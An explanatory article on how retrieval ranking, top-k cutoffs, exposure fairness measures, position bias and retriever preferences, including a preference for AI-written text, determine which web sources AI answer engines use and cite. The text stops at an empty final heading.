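# How retrieval ranking shapes what AI answers say and which sources they credit

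## How a model answers a question from retrieved pages

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search component looks through a collection of documents, selects a few, and gives their text to a language model along with the question. Without retrieval, the model answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and leaves out a great deal. The collection may be a company's files, Wikipedia or the open web. Answer engines, such as ChatGPT search and Google's AI Mode, are public products that use RAG over the web and write answers with links to sources.

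Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, describe the procedure as a sequence of steps. The system turns the user's input into a search query. A retriever compares the query with the documents and returns a ranked list. The system keeps only the first k entries and combines them with the user's input into a prompt. The generator, a language model, uses that prompt to write the answer. Products then attach citations to the answer. A page left out of the prompt can be added later only if the system searches again.

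### From the question to the search queries

In the interface OpenAI recommends to software developers, a model with a search tool decides from the prompt whether to search. When a model does search, it seldom uses the user's exact words as the query. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for news of cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, try a narrower query. The query can also include personal details. If ChatGPT has stored that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan restaurants in that city.

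According to the trade news site PPC Land, Google's AI Mode breaks one request into many related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Other systems search in rounds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a tool that lets the model reword its query based on what it found and search again before answering. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's faster settings mostly searched once, while a slower "thinking" setting usually searched more than once, with narrower queries each time.

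The retriever works from a query the model writes and may never receive the user's original question. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, recorded the queries behind ChatGPT's answers to commercial questions. ChatGPT wrote new queries for every answer and sometimes added the current year or a brand the user had not mentioned. A query that names one company favours pages about that company before the retriever has scored any pages.

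### How a retriever scores a page

No model can read a whole collection each time someone asks a question. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words, from which their retriever had to pick perhaps 20 to 100. Retrievers use different methods to score each passage on how well it fits the query, then sort the passages by score.

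Keyword retrieval counts words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a document points for each query word it contains and adds them up. Rare words earn more than common ones, and long documents take a discount because they contain more words of every kind. For a single query word the points are

weight of the word × n / (n + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

where n is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and k₁ and b are constants that the engineer chooses (k₁ has nothing to do with the k of the top-k cut). Take a page of average length and set k₁ to 1.5. One mention then earns 40% of the most that the word can bring, two mentions earn 57%, and ten earn 87%, so there is little to gain from repeating a word over and over. BM25 is fast and its scores are easy to explain, but it is literal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual illustration: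 a search for "car" misses a document that only ever says "automobile".

One remedy keeps the word index and lets a language model set the weights. *SPLADE* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2021) used a model that gives each document a weight for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. Most of the weights are zero, which is why the approach is called "learned sparse retrieval". Important words get high weights, filler words tend to get zero, and related words that the document never uses can get a weight too. For a short text about correcting bow legs, the model gave "bow" a weight of 2.56 and "through" 0.43, and it added "leg", "bones" and "treatment", which are not in the text. The model weights the words of the query in the same way. To score a document, the system multiplies each word's weight in the query by its weight in the document and adds up the products.

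Instead of matching words, an embedder turns the query and each passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and scores each passage by how close its vector is to the query's. Karpukhin and colleagues used vectors of 768 numbers and measured closeness by the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and sums the results. They trained the system on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that matching pairs would score higher than mismatched ones. Such a retriever can connect a question about "the bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage about "the villain Sauron". On real questions typed into Google, their system placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78% of questions, against 59% for BM25. BM25 did better on a different set, 69% to 63%. The people who wrote those questions were looking at the passages and, as Karpukhin and colleagues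 point out, reused much of the wording. Which page ranks first therefore depends on the page, the scoring method and the phrasing of the query.

An embedder computes its passage vectors before any question is asked, so it is fast but cannot compare question and passage closely. Many systems therefore add a reranker, which examines each of the retriever's top candidates together with the query and reorders them. This is too slow for millions of passages, so the reranker runs second and can only promote pages that the retriever has already found. ChatGPT appears to do something similar. Chen and Koudas report that a single search call sends about four queries and returns one pooled, re-ranked list. The order of that list followed closeness in meaning more than shared keywords, but neither explained much of it. The rest came from signals that Chen and Koudas could not observe.

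### Why the same query gives the same order

This scoring normally involves no chance, so the same query, run against the same documents with the same software, produces the same scores and the same ranked list. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* by running each query five times. Every run returned identical documents in identical order, even with the approximate search methods that engineers often suspect of randomness, as long as the random settings used to build the index stayed fixed.

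The list of retrieved documents changes when the index or the embedder changes. When Wang and colleagues added about 2,000 documents to an index of about 8,000, roughly a fifth of the original top 50 dropped out, and the rest stayed in the same order relative to one another. Changing the embedder altered the list far more. Any two of the three widely used embedders they compared agreed on only about half of the top 50.

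Live answer engines are less consistent, because rewording a query can change which pages they retrieve. Still, when Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT each question 20 times, a small core of pages came back in most runs, while many others appeared only once.

### Four pages about running shoes

Kim and Diaz use a question about running shoes to show the effect of a fixed order. In a slightly adapted version of their example, someone asks which running shoes to buy, and four makers, A, B, C and D, each have a page that would help equally in answering. The retriever still has to rank the pages. Suppose it scores them 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79. The system passes only the top two pages, A and B, to the model, leaving out C and D.

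This is the top-k cut, with k set to 2. The model reads B and not C because B scored one hundredth of a point higher. If a thousand more people send the same query, the model receives only A and B each time.

Systems keep only some of the retrieved text because a model can take in only so much at a time, and because more text adds cost and delay. Kim and Diaz kept five documents in their experiments. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search material but doesn't promise a particular number of sources.

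The answer will probably compare the shoes of A and B, using what those two makers chose to put on their pages, and it will look complete. C would also have come third on an ordinary page of search results, but the user could have scrolled down to it, which isn't possible in a written answer.

The answer may still name C and D. They may have appeared in the model's training data, or A's page may compare its shoe with C's, in which case C appears as a rival describes it. Models often name brands from memory. In Chen and Koudas's data, nearly half of the brands that ChatGPT brought up unprompted were not mentioned on any page it cited. But when Chen and Koudas replayed their questions, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned, so the maker of shoe C can hope for a mention, but its page will not get a link.

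### From the prompt to the citations

The generator receives the question and the two remaining pages as one stretch of text, usually with instructions from the operator (the company that runs the product). It may use both pages, rely mainly on one, or answer mostly from what it learned in training.

Citations are returned separately from the text of the answer. In OpenAI's developer interface, they are annotations that each give a web address, a title and the place in the text where the citation belongs. Another field lists every page consulted, which OpenAI notes is often more than the number cited. OpenAI requires developers who display web results to show the citations as clickable links. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lets developers turn inline citations off. The response then lists the sources found during the search but doesn't show which source supports which sentence, so whether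 a reader can see where a claim came from depends partly on the product's settings.

### Where a page can drop out

A page can fail to reach the user at five points, each controlled by different people and systems.

1. Not retrieved. The page never enters the ranked list. Its publisher has some say, since OpenAI asks site owners to admit its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, if they want to be eligible, though it guarantees nobody a place. Google warns publishers that making separate pages for every fan-out query in order to manipulate its results breaks its spam policy. The search provider, which keeps the index and ranks the pages, has more power, and it can be a different company from the operator: for business and university customers, ChatGPT may send queries to Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI. The operator or developer can restrict a search to chosen websites or block others. The model,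 for its part, writes the query.

2. Retrieved but cut. This is what happened to C and D. The search provider's ranking, with any reranking by the operator, sets the order, and the operator sets how much gets through. Some models can also open pages from the results to read more, and there the model takes part in the selection.

3. Read but unused. The page is in the prompt and leaves no trace in the answer, perhaps because B's page only repeats what A's page has already covered. This is the model's doing, within the operator's instructions.

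4. Used but uncited. The answer takes a fact about cushioning from B's page, and the link goes to A or to nobody. The model places the citations and the operator decides whether to display them.

5. Cited but unvisited. The link is there, but the user already has an answer and does not click. That choice is the user's, though the operator decides how prominent the link is. The maker gets a credit and no visitor.

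Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, argues for measuring such stages separately because a change to a page can help it at one stage and hurt it at another. The chances at each stage also multiply. If an engine retrieves a page for one relevant question in ten and cites it half the times it retrieves it, the page is cited for one relevant question in twenty. Even if the engine cited the page every time it retrieved it, the rate would be only one in ten.

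Publishers can rarely tell which stage kept an answer from crediting their page. As Martinez points out, they generally see neither the full list of retrieved pages nor the scores. The maker of shoe D sees only an answer without a link to its page, which would look the same whether the crawler missed the page, the cut removed it, or the model read it and credited someone else. Researchers can learn more when an operator releases the list of consulted pages. Chen and Koudas used such a list to separate the pages that ChatGPT passed over from those that its search never found.

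## What it means for a source to be seen by a model

In the running-shoe example, the pages of makers A and B reach the model on every request, and the pages of C and D never do. Researchers measure this as exposure, which is how often a source reaches the reader of the results over many requests. They first defined it for people looking at search pages, and Kim and Diaz later adapted it to language models.

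### Exposure to people

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes exposure as a scarce resource that ranking systems allocate and that can determine whether a job applicant gets an interview. Its example is a website that shows employers six software engineers. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run the search would find that applicant relevant.

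Sorting by score puts every man above every woman. A standard formula sets the attention at position j to 1/log₂(1 + j), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.36 for sixth. The men then get 0.71 on average and the women 0.39, or 45% less, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. (Singh and Joachims give the shortfall as 30%, but the formula they state yields 45%.)

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose that attention should be proportional to relevance, so a candidate who is twice as relevant gets twice the attention. A single ranking can rarely achieve this, because people's reading habits determine how much attention drops from one position to the next, regardless of how far apart the relevance scores are. The researchers therefore spread attention over a series of rankings. Their system totals each candidate's attention and relevance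 across the rankings and moves up those whose attention has fallen behind their relevance, while limiting how much the quality of any one list may suffer.

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) introduced expected exposure, the measure that Kim and Diaz adapted. It is the average attention an item receives when people send the same query repeatedly, and Diaz and colleagues argue that it should be equal for all items of the same relevance. Calculating it requires a model of the reader. In one of their models, the reader always looks at the first result and continues from each result to the next with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, the pages of A, B, C and D get exposures of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Equal treatment would give each page the average, 0.47. No fixed order can achieve that, because some page always comes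 fourth.

### Exposure to a model

Kim and Diaz replace the human reader with a simpler one. A document within the top k counts as fully seen and gets 1, and a document below the cut gets 0. Its exposure is the average of these ones and zeros over all the rankings the system might produce, weighted by how likely each ranking is:

exposure = Σ (probability of a ranking) × (1 if the document is in its top k, otherwise 0)

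When k is 2, the fixed order gives the four shoe pages exposures of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The human reader reached B's page half the time and C's page a quarter of the time, so B's page gains exposure with the model and C's page loses all of it.

The next step is to calculate how much exposure each document should have. Kim and Diaz imagine an ideal retriever that always puts the useful documents first, in random order. Let m be the number of useful documents. If m is no larger than k, all the useful documents fit, so each has a target of 1, and the other documents share any places left over. If m is larger than k, the useful documents share the places, so each has a target of k/m, and the other documents have a target of 0. With four equally useful shoe pages and two places, each page has a target of 2/4, or 0.5.

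To find how far a system is from the target, take the difference for each document, square it and add up the squares. Multiplying out splits the result into three parts:

distance = Σ (exposure − target)² = EE-D − 2 × EE-R + Σ target²

where

EE-D = Σ exposure²

EE-R = Σ exposure × target

EE-D stands for expected exposure disparity. The exposures of all documents always add up to k, and a sum of squares is smallest when the total is spread evenly, so a higher EE-D means more uneven exposure. EE-R, expected exposure relevance, measures ranking quality, because it rises as more of the exposure goes to useful documents. The last part does not depend on the system at all. (Diaz and colleagues, who introduced the split, count the factor 2 as part of EE-R.)

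Suppose the collection also holds pages E and F, which are about socks and do not help answer the question. The makers' pages keep their target of 0.5, and E and F each have a target of 0.

| What the system passes on (k = 2) | Exposure of A, B, C, D | Exposure of E, F | EE-D | EE-R | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A and B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of A to D at random | 0.5 each | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
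| Two of all six at random | 0.33 each | 0.33 each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always E and F | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Randomly ordering the four makers' pages instead of fixing their order halves the disparity. Quality doesn't change, because the model gets two useful pages either way. Shuffling all six pages lowers the disparity further but gives a third of the exposure to pages about socks. The first and last rows have the same EE-D, so EE-D means little without EE-R.

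A fixed order always treats equally relevant pages unequally when the readers are human, but it need not do so with Kim and Diaz's reader. If the operator raised k to 4, the fixed order would pass on all four makers' pages and the distance would be 0, though the prompt would be longer. Unequal treatment arises when there are more useful pages than places in the prompt, which is probably common on the web. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web for answers to 129 everyday questions. Of the 1,465 documents they then reviewed, 76% contained a passage supporting at least one fact that the answer needed.

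### One request and many

On any single request, only two of the four makers are included. The distance from the target is 1 whichever two they are, so for that one answer a random draw is no closer than a fixed order.

The difference shows when requests repeat. If the system passes on A and B the first time and C and D the second, the distance over both requests is 0. Random draws approach 0 more slowly. With four pages and two places, the average distance after N random draws is 1/N, or 0.1 after ten requests and 0.01 after a hundred. Nobody can tell from one answer whether a system is fair in this sense, and the maker of a page that answers a rare question may wait years for the average to settle.

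Biega and colleagues could shorten the wait because they keep running totals across different queries, so a page that gets too little exposure on one question can catch up on another. Diaz and colleagues object that a system might then make up for a page's lost exposure on questions the page does not suit. For example, Shoe C could get no exposure on questions about running shoes and make up the total in answers about hiking boots. Diaz and colleagues therefore count exposure separately for each information need, as do Kim and Diaz.

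### Relevance and utility

All these calculations require a decision about which documents have equal merit, the quality that makes a document deserve exposure. Biega and colleagues use the system's own relevance score as the best available proxy for merit, but add that equal attention for everyone may be better where there is reason to think the scores are biased. If the four shoe pages shared two places in proportion to their scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, A would have an exposure of 0.51 and D 0.49, compared with 1 and 0 under the fixed order.

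Kim and Diaz judge a document by its utility, which is what it does for the generator's answer, rather than by its relevance, which is how well it matches the question. They score the generator's answer to a question without any document, then score its answer to the same question with one document. If the score rises, the document is useful. A document's utility therefore depends on the generator as well as the question.

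Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply nearly the same test, marking each answer right or wrong. A passage passes only if it is relevant, the model can use it, and the model could not already answer the question without it. They tested four fairly small open models on factual questions for which people had already picked out the best passages. On two of the three datasets, only about half of these passages helped a given model. Readability seems to be part of the reason, since the passages that helped tended to have wording the model could predict more easily.

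Passages that helped one model were often less useful to another. Each model did best with the passages that had helped it individually, next best with the ones people had picked, and worst with those that had helped a different model. On real questions typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36% correctly with no passages, 58% with the retriever's top 20, 70% with the passages people had picked, and 80% with the ones that had helped it. The 80% is a ceiling that no live system can count on reaching, because Zhang and colleagues needed the correct answers to find those passages.

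A document can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) studied distractors, which are passages on the right subject that do not contain the answer. They gave a model one distractor at a time, told it to decline if the answer was missing, and rated the distractor as stronger the more likely the model was to answer anyway. They then gave six models one passage with the answer and four distractors. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with strong distractors than with weak ones. Ordinary relevance labels do not record this difference, because they mark both kinds as irrelevant.

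Utility is therefore the better guide for building a system that answers well, but in some ordinary cases it is a poor measure of what a source deserves.

Under Kim and Diaz's definition, a newspaper can lose its claim to exposure because its reporting spread so widely. Suppose it uncovered a scandal some years ago, and the story became so well known that the model learned it in training and now answers questions about it correctly without help. The newspaper's page then has zero utility and no more claim to exposure than an irrelevant page. Such cases are not rare. On a set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% correctly with no passage, and no passage, however good, could have positive utility for the questions it got right. Zhang and colleagues accept that a page may still be valuable in such cases, for instance by giving the user something to check the answer against, but their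 score doesn't include this value.

Trappolini and colleagues define utility in a way that avoids the problem. If a passage contains the answer, it scores higher the more likely the model is to answer from it rather than decline, and they don't lower the score for what the model already knew. The newspaper's page keeps its value under this definition, but so does every later article that repeats the story. The score doesn't distinguish the newspaper that did the reporting from the sites that copied it.

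Copied articles complicate how places in the prompt are shared among sources. Suppose two newspapers print the same wire story word for word, while a local paper covers the same events independently. Any one of the three pages is enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one, so all three count as useful. If the prompt has room for two pages, each page has a target of appearing in two thirds of prompts. A system that meets this target by drawing pairs at random will include both copies in one third of prompts, where the second copy adds nothing. The three publishers appear equally often, but the wire story is in every prompt and the local paper's account is in only two thirds of them. Scoring each copy by what it adds to the other would give one of the two newspapers zero, and which one would depend only on the order of the calculation.

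Two pages can also be useful only together. Suppose someone asks whether shoe C is good for winter running. One page says that the shoe has a certain foam in its sole, and another says that this foam hardens in the cold. Neither page alone improves the answer, so both score zero, although together they answer the question. Kim and Diaz, and Zhang and colleagues, acknowledge that scoring one document at a time misses such combinations. Kim and Diaz defend this method as a reasonable approximation because, in their experiments, rankings that did well on these scores also tended to produce better answers.

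### Whether the model uses every position equally

Kim and Diaz's definition gives every document in the prompt the same exposure, from the first to the k-th. They chose it for simplicity and thought it was roughly right for the short inputs they tested. They expect it to be less accurate for long inputs.

The best-known evidence against equal attention is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle of the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models. Each prompt held 20 documents, one of them with the answer, and they put that one in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th place in turn. This is the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between a model's best place and its worst:

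| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (the smallest) | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did better with the answer at either end than in the middle, but the effect is far smaller than it was in 2023. It shrank further when Li and colleagues let the DeepSeek models reason at length before answering. Even the 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 may be an overestimate. That is about ten answers out of 500, and chance alone will usually produce a small gap between the best and worst of five results. Li and colleagues also made the test easier by picking the other 19 documents at random, so few of them can have looked relevant.

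Real search results often contain distractors, passages that can mislead a model. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found a strong distractor in the top ten results for more than 60% of questions when an embedder retrieved the passages. In an artificial test, moving one good passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by up to 5 points. They then tried a real retriever's top five passages in five orders: the retriever's own, the reverse, a random shuffle, and two based on each model's positional bias. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 74.3% and 75.5% with every order. No order differed significantly from shuffling for any of the four models.

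Cuconasu and colleagues explain this by pointing out that retrievers rank the strongest distractors high, along with the passages that contain the answer. A favoured position makes a passage with the answer more helpful and a distractor more harmful, and over many questions the two effects roughly cancel. Trappolini and colleagues found something similar when they built a formula to predict from the retrieved passages whether a model would answer correctly. Giving each position its own weight hardly improved the predictions.

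The size of the effect depends on the conditions. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested prompts that included images and reports that models used the middle positions less as the number of documents grew. *Lost at the End* (2026), also on images, found an advantage for passages near the start, and notes earlier work in which the favoured positions differed between model families. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the advantage of the start shrinks as the prompt gets longer, and that the weakness in the middle disappears once the prompt fills more than half of the model's context window. No single set of position weights would therefore suit every model and prompt.

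All these tests measure whether the answer is correct, but a publisher most wants to know whether the answer links to its page. If two publishers' pages contain the same fact, the model can answer correctly from either, but it may link to only one.

In *What Gets Cited* (2026), Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar of the software company Sprinklr gave six models two product reviews at a time and recorded which one each answer cited first. When only the order differed, the models almost always cited the review listed first, with estimated odds of at least 1,795 to 1 for every model. Across all the tests, about 86% of answers linked to only one page, so the other review usually got no link.

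Selvam and Ghosh found that position had a much weaker effect in more realistic searches. GPT-5.4 cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 43% of those at rank 5, but search engines also put better pages higher. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of pages that were returned by the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages, kept the rest of the search record the same, and had the model write the answer again. Being the higher of the two raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, but a second check on separate data found no increase. A swap could move a page by fewer than four places, so these results are not directly comparable with the 42-point gap between ranks 1 and 5. Citations also varied by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh reran identical prompts, 15% of the decisions on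 whether to cite a page changed.

The number of links probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Answers in Vishwakarma and colleagues' study mostly had one link, so the order determined which of two equally good reviews got it. GPT-5.4's answers typically cited six pages, enough to include both pages in a pair. Kim and Diaz's definition is a fair approximation for answers with several links, where making the cut matters much more than the order above it. But in an answer with a single link, A's and B's pages would count as equally exposed under that definition even if A's page got nearly all the credit.

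## Which sources retrievers favour

Over many different questions, a retriever returns some pages constantly and others almost never, including some that would have been useful.

### Counting how often a page comes up

Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, introduced the standard measure, which is how often a document turns up over a large set of queries. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) uses a simple form of it:

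retrievability = Σ (number of users who send the query) × (1 if the document ranks above the cut, otherwise 0)

Kim and Diaz's exposure measure uses the same one-or-zero scores as retrievability, but averages them over the possible rankings for one question. Retrievability adds the scores up across different questions, and counts a document's appearance whether or not the document was useful.

Suppose ten people each send a different query about running shoes, and the system passes on two of the four makers' pages each time. A's page comes up for nine queries, B's for seven, C's for three and D's for one. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, turns these counts into one number. Put the N pages in order from least to most retrieved, and let i be a page's place in that order:

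Gini = Σ (2i − N − 1) × (retrievability of page i) / (N × total retrievability)

For the shoe pages this is (−3 × 1 − 1 × 3 + 1 × 7 + 3 × 9) / (4 × 20), or 0.35. If every page came up five times, the result would be 0. If A and B came up every time, it would be 0.5, the maximum when the retriever returns two of four pages. In a large collection the maximum is close to 1.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for the websites that four answer engines cited on politics, health and the environment. This figure covers only sites cited at least once, and it would be higher if it included all the sites the engines could have cited but never did.

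### Three causes of an uneven result

People use "retriever bias" to mean three things. The first is a skewed collection. If 80 of the 100 pages about running shoes come from maker A, a retriever that picked among them at random would return A's pages 80% of the time. The second is skewed scoring, where A's page gets a higher score for something irrelevant to the question, such as its length. The third is a difference in quality. A's page may score higher because it is better, for example because it reports test results while the others offer slogans. Retraining the retriever helps only when the scoring is skewed.

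The Gini coefficient cannot distinguish between these causes. Suppose A's page is relevant to nine of the ten queries, B's to seven, C's to three and D's to one, and each page comes up for exactly those queries. The 0.35 then reflects only what people asked. *Findability* (2023) proposes counting only the queries to which a document is relevant, which would give these four pages a Gini of 0. But unevenness is not always harmless. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems Using Structural Equation Modelling* (2018) cites a finding by Wilkie and Azzopardi that systems with less uneven retrievability tended to do better on some measures of performance.

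To test whether the scoring favours a feature, a researcher can write two versions of a document that differ only in that feature, score both against the same query, and repeat this for hundreds of queries. The collection's make-up cannot explain a difference in scores because both versions are in the collection, and quality cannot explain it if the feature does not affect the answer. To detect a skewed collection, the researcher compares a group's share of the results with its share of the relevant pages. To test whether quality explains the preference, the researcher checks whether the favoured documents are more often right.

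Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, added five AI-written documents per question to a collection of human text. On trivia questions, the share with a correct answer in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%, so many of the AI documents deserved their high ranking. On real questions typed into Google, the embedding model BGE gave AI documents 81% of the top five places, but the share of questions with a correct answer there fell from 77% to 73%. With 200 questions, the drop could be chance, but the AI documents clearly didn't rank highly because they were correct more often.

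### Short passages, early matches and exact names

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, ran paired tests on widely used embedders. They started from Wikipedia text in which people had already marked the facts, turned facts into questions, and built two documents for each of 250 questions per test. In these four tests both documents contained the answer:

| What differed | Version that scored higher | Version that scored lower |
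|---|---|---|
| Length | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | The answer sentence at the start | The answer sentence at the end |
| Wording | The subject's name as the question gives it | A longer form of the same name |
| Repetition | Two extra sentences that name the subject | Two extra sentences that do not |

Length probably has this effect because an embedder represents the whole passage with a single vector, so sentences on other topics dilute the part that answers the question. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the advantage of early text to training. They cite earlier work in which the advantage appeared in the first stage of training and grew in the second.

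These preferences were very consistent. For exact names, the test statistic was 14 for one embedder and 17 for another, where anything above 1.97 counts as significant. The statistic measures how reliably the scores differed, not how many places a page would lose in a real ranking.

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested retrievers on pairs of documents in which those preferences all favoured the one without the answer. That document repeated the subject's name and said something about it. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. Eight retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8% of the time. Few real pages bury a fact in text about something else, so these figures describe a worst case. But they show that a retriever can score a passage highly for naming the right subject, even if the passage doesn't answer the question.

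A preference for short passages can help the user, because when two passages contain the same answer, the shorter one leaves more room in the prompt. It hurts publishers of thorough articles, because the extra detail lowers an article's score. Splitting every article into passages of equal length, as Karpukhin and colleagues did with Wikipedia, removes most of the difference in length, but an answer can still come at the end of its passage.

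### Text written by AI

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had language models rewrite every document in two collections, one of 5,183 scientific abstracts and one of about 110,000 Wikipedia passages. Human judges compared a sample of the originals with their rewrites and found the two equally relevant to the question in at least 98% of pairs. When both versions were in the same collection, embedders tended to rank the rewrite higher, which Dai and colleagues called source bias.

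Later work found that the preference depends on training. Embedders often learn in two stages, first from unlabelled text and then from questions paired with passages that people have marked as answers. The usual source of these pairs is MS MARCO, a large set of questions that people typed into Bing. Dai and colleagues had tested only finished models. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced their result and then tested embedders before and after the second stage. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top result was a correct document, split by who wrote it:

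| Embedder | Abstracts: human original | Abstracts: AI rewrite | Wikipedia: human original | Wikipedia: AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, before labelled data | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Contriever, after | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, before labelled data | 5.3 | 20.3 | 33.2 | 19.7 |
| E5, after | 26.0 | 32.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

Before training on labelled data, Contriever favoured human-written text in both collections, while E5 favoured AI-generated text in one and human-written text in the other. After training, both retrievers favoured AI-generated text in both collections.

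Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern with 13 embedders and 14 datasets. The five embedders trained mainly on labelled pairs favoured AI text on every dataset, and 61 of those 70 results were statistically significant. General-purpose embedders varied. GTE favoured AI text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12. An operator that switches embedders can therefore reverse the preference unintentionally.

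Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to the labels. The passages that people marked as answers in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, and AI rewrites tend to be more fluent than human originals. An embedder that has learned to treat fluency as a sign of relevance will therefore score AI text higher. The AI rewrites were often shorter, but length does not explain the preference, because the embedders trained on labelled pairs still preferred the rewrites after Huang and colleagues lengthened them. The researchers also reduced the preference by choosing training examples more evenly and by removing the part of the vector associated with it.

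Researchers disagree about how much fluency itself matters. They measure it by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the wording. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity. Xion and Nejdl calculated perplexity from the embedders' own internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as chance. Huang and colleagues found a link between perplexity and scores over 57.6 million query-document pairs, but the correlation was never stronger than 0.033. Predictable wording can therefore explain very little of the variation in scores, so the embedders have probably picked up other features that labelled answers share with AI text.

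### Popular subjects and widely used languages

Training on labelled data also seems to make embedders favour popular subjects. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a document's vector alone, without a query, whether people had labelled the document relevant. The predictions were also accurate on new documents and were consistent across three embedders. Documents with low predictions were harder to retrieve even for questions they answered, including when the researchers compared closely matched documents. The effect was weaker and less consistent for BM25.

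The favoured documents were mostly self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. Niche, fragmentary or very technical documents did worse, often because nobody had judged them when the training data was made. A specialist forum post that answers a rare question may therefore be at a disadvantage to a general overview. Fayyaz and colleagues cite a related 2021 finding that embedders favour common names over rare ones.

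Smaller languages and dialects may face a similar handicap, because people have labelled less text in them and an embedder that scores a variant of a name lower may do the same to a regional spelling. But the experiments by Fayyaz, Dai, Huang and their colleagues all used English text, so they don't show how large such a handicap is. A paired test could measure it by comparing scores for translations of the same passage, or for standard and dialect versions of it, that speakers judged equally good. Language can also matter before scoring. If a system searches only in English for a question asked in Chinese, as ChatGPT sometimes does, pages in Chinese have little chance of being retrieved, regardless of how the embedder would score them.

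### Language models as rerankers

Dai and colleagues found that rerankers favoured AI rewrites even more strongly than first-stage retrievers did. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a reranker's effect depended on the list it received. On the questions typed into Google, AI documents held 34% of the top five places in BM25's list, and three rerankers raised this share to between 62% and 66%. AI documents already held 81% of the top five places in BGE's list, and the same rerankers left that share unchanged or lowered it, in one case to 67%. Some of the increase over BM25 may reflect quality, since the AI documents were direct answers to the questions.

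General chat models, which can also serve as rerankers, have shown preferences based on whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between products, and between academic papers, and favoured those described by a model over those described by a person. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that models told who had written each source could instead favour sources with a human author when attributing their answers. A reranker's preference may therefore depend on whether it is given authorship information along with the text.

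### The feedback loop

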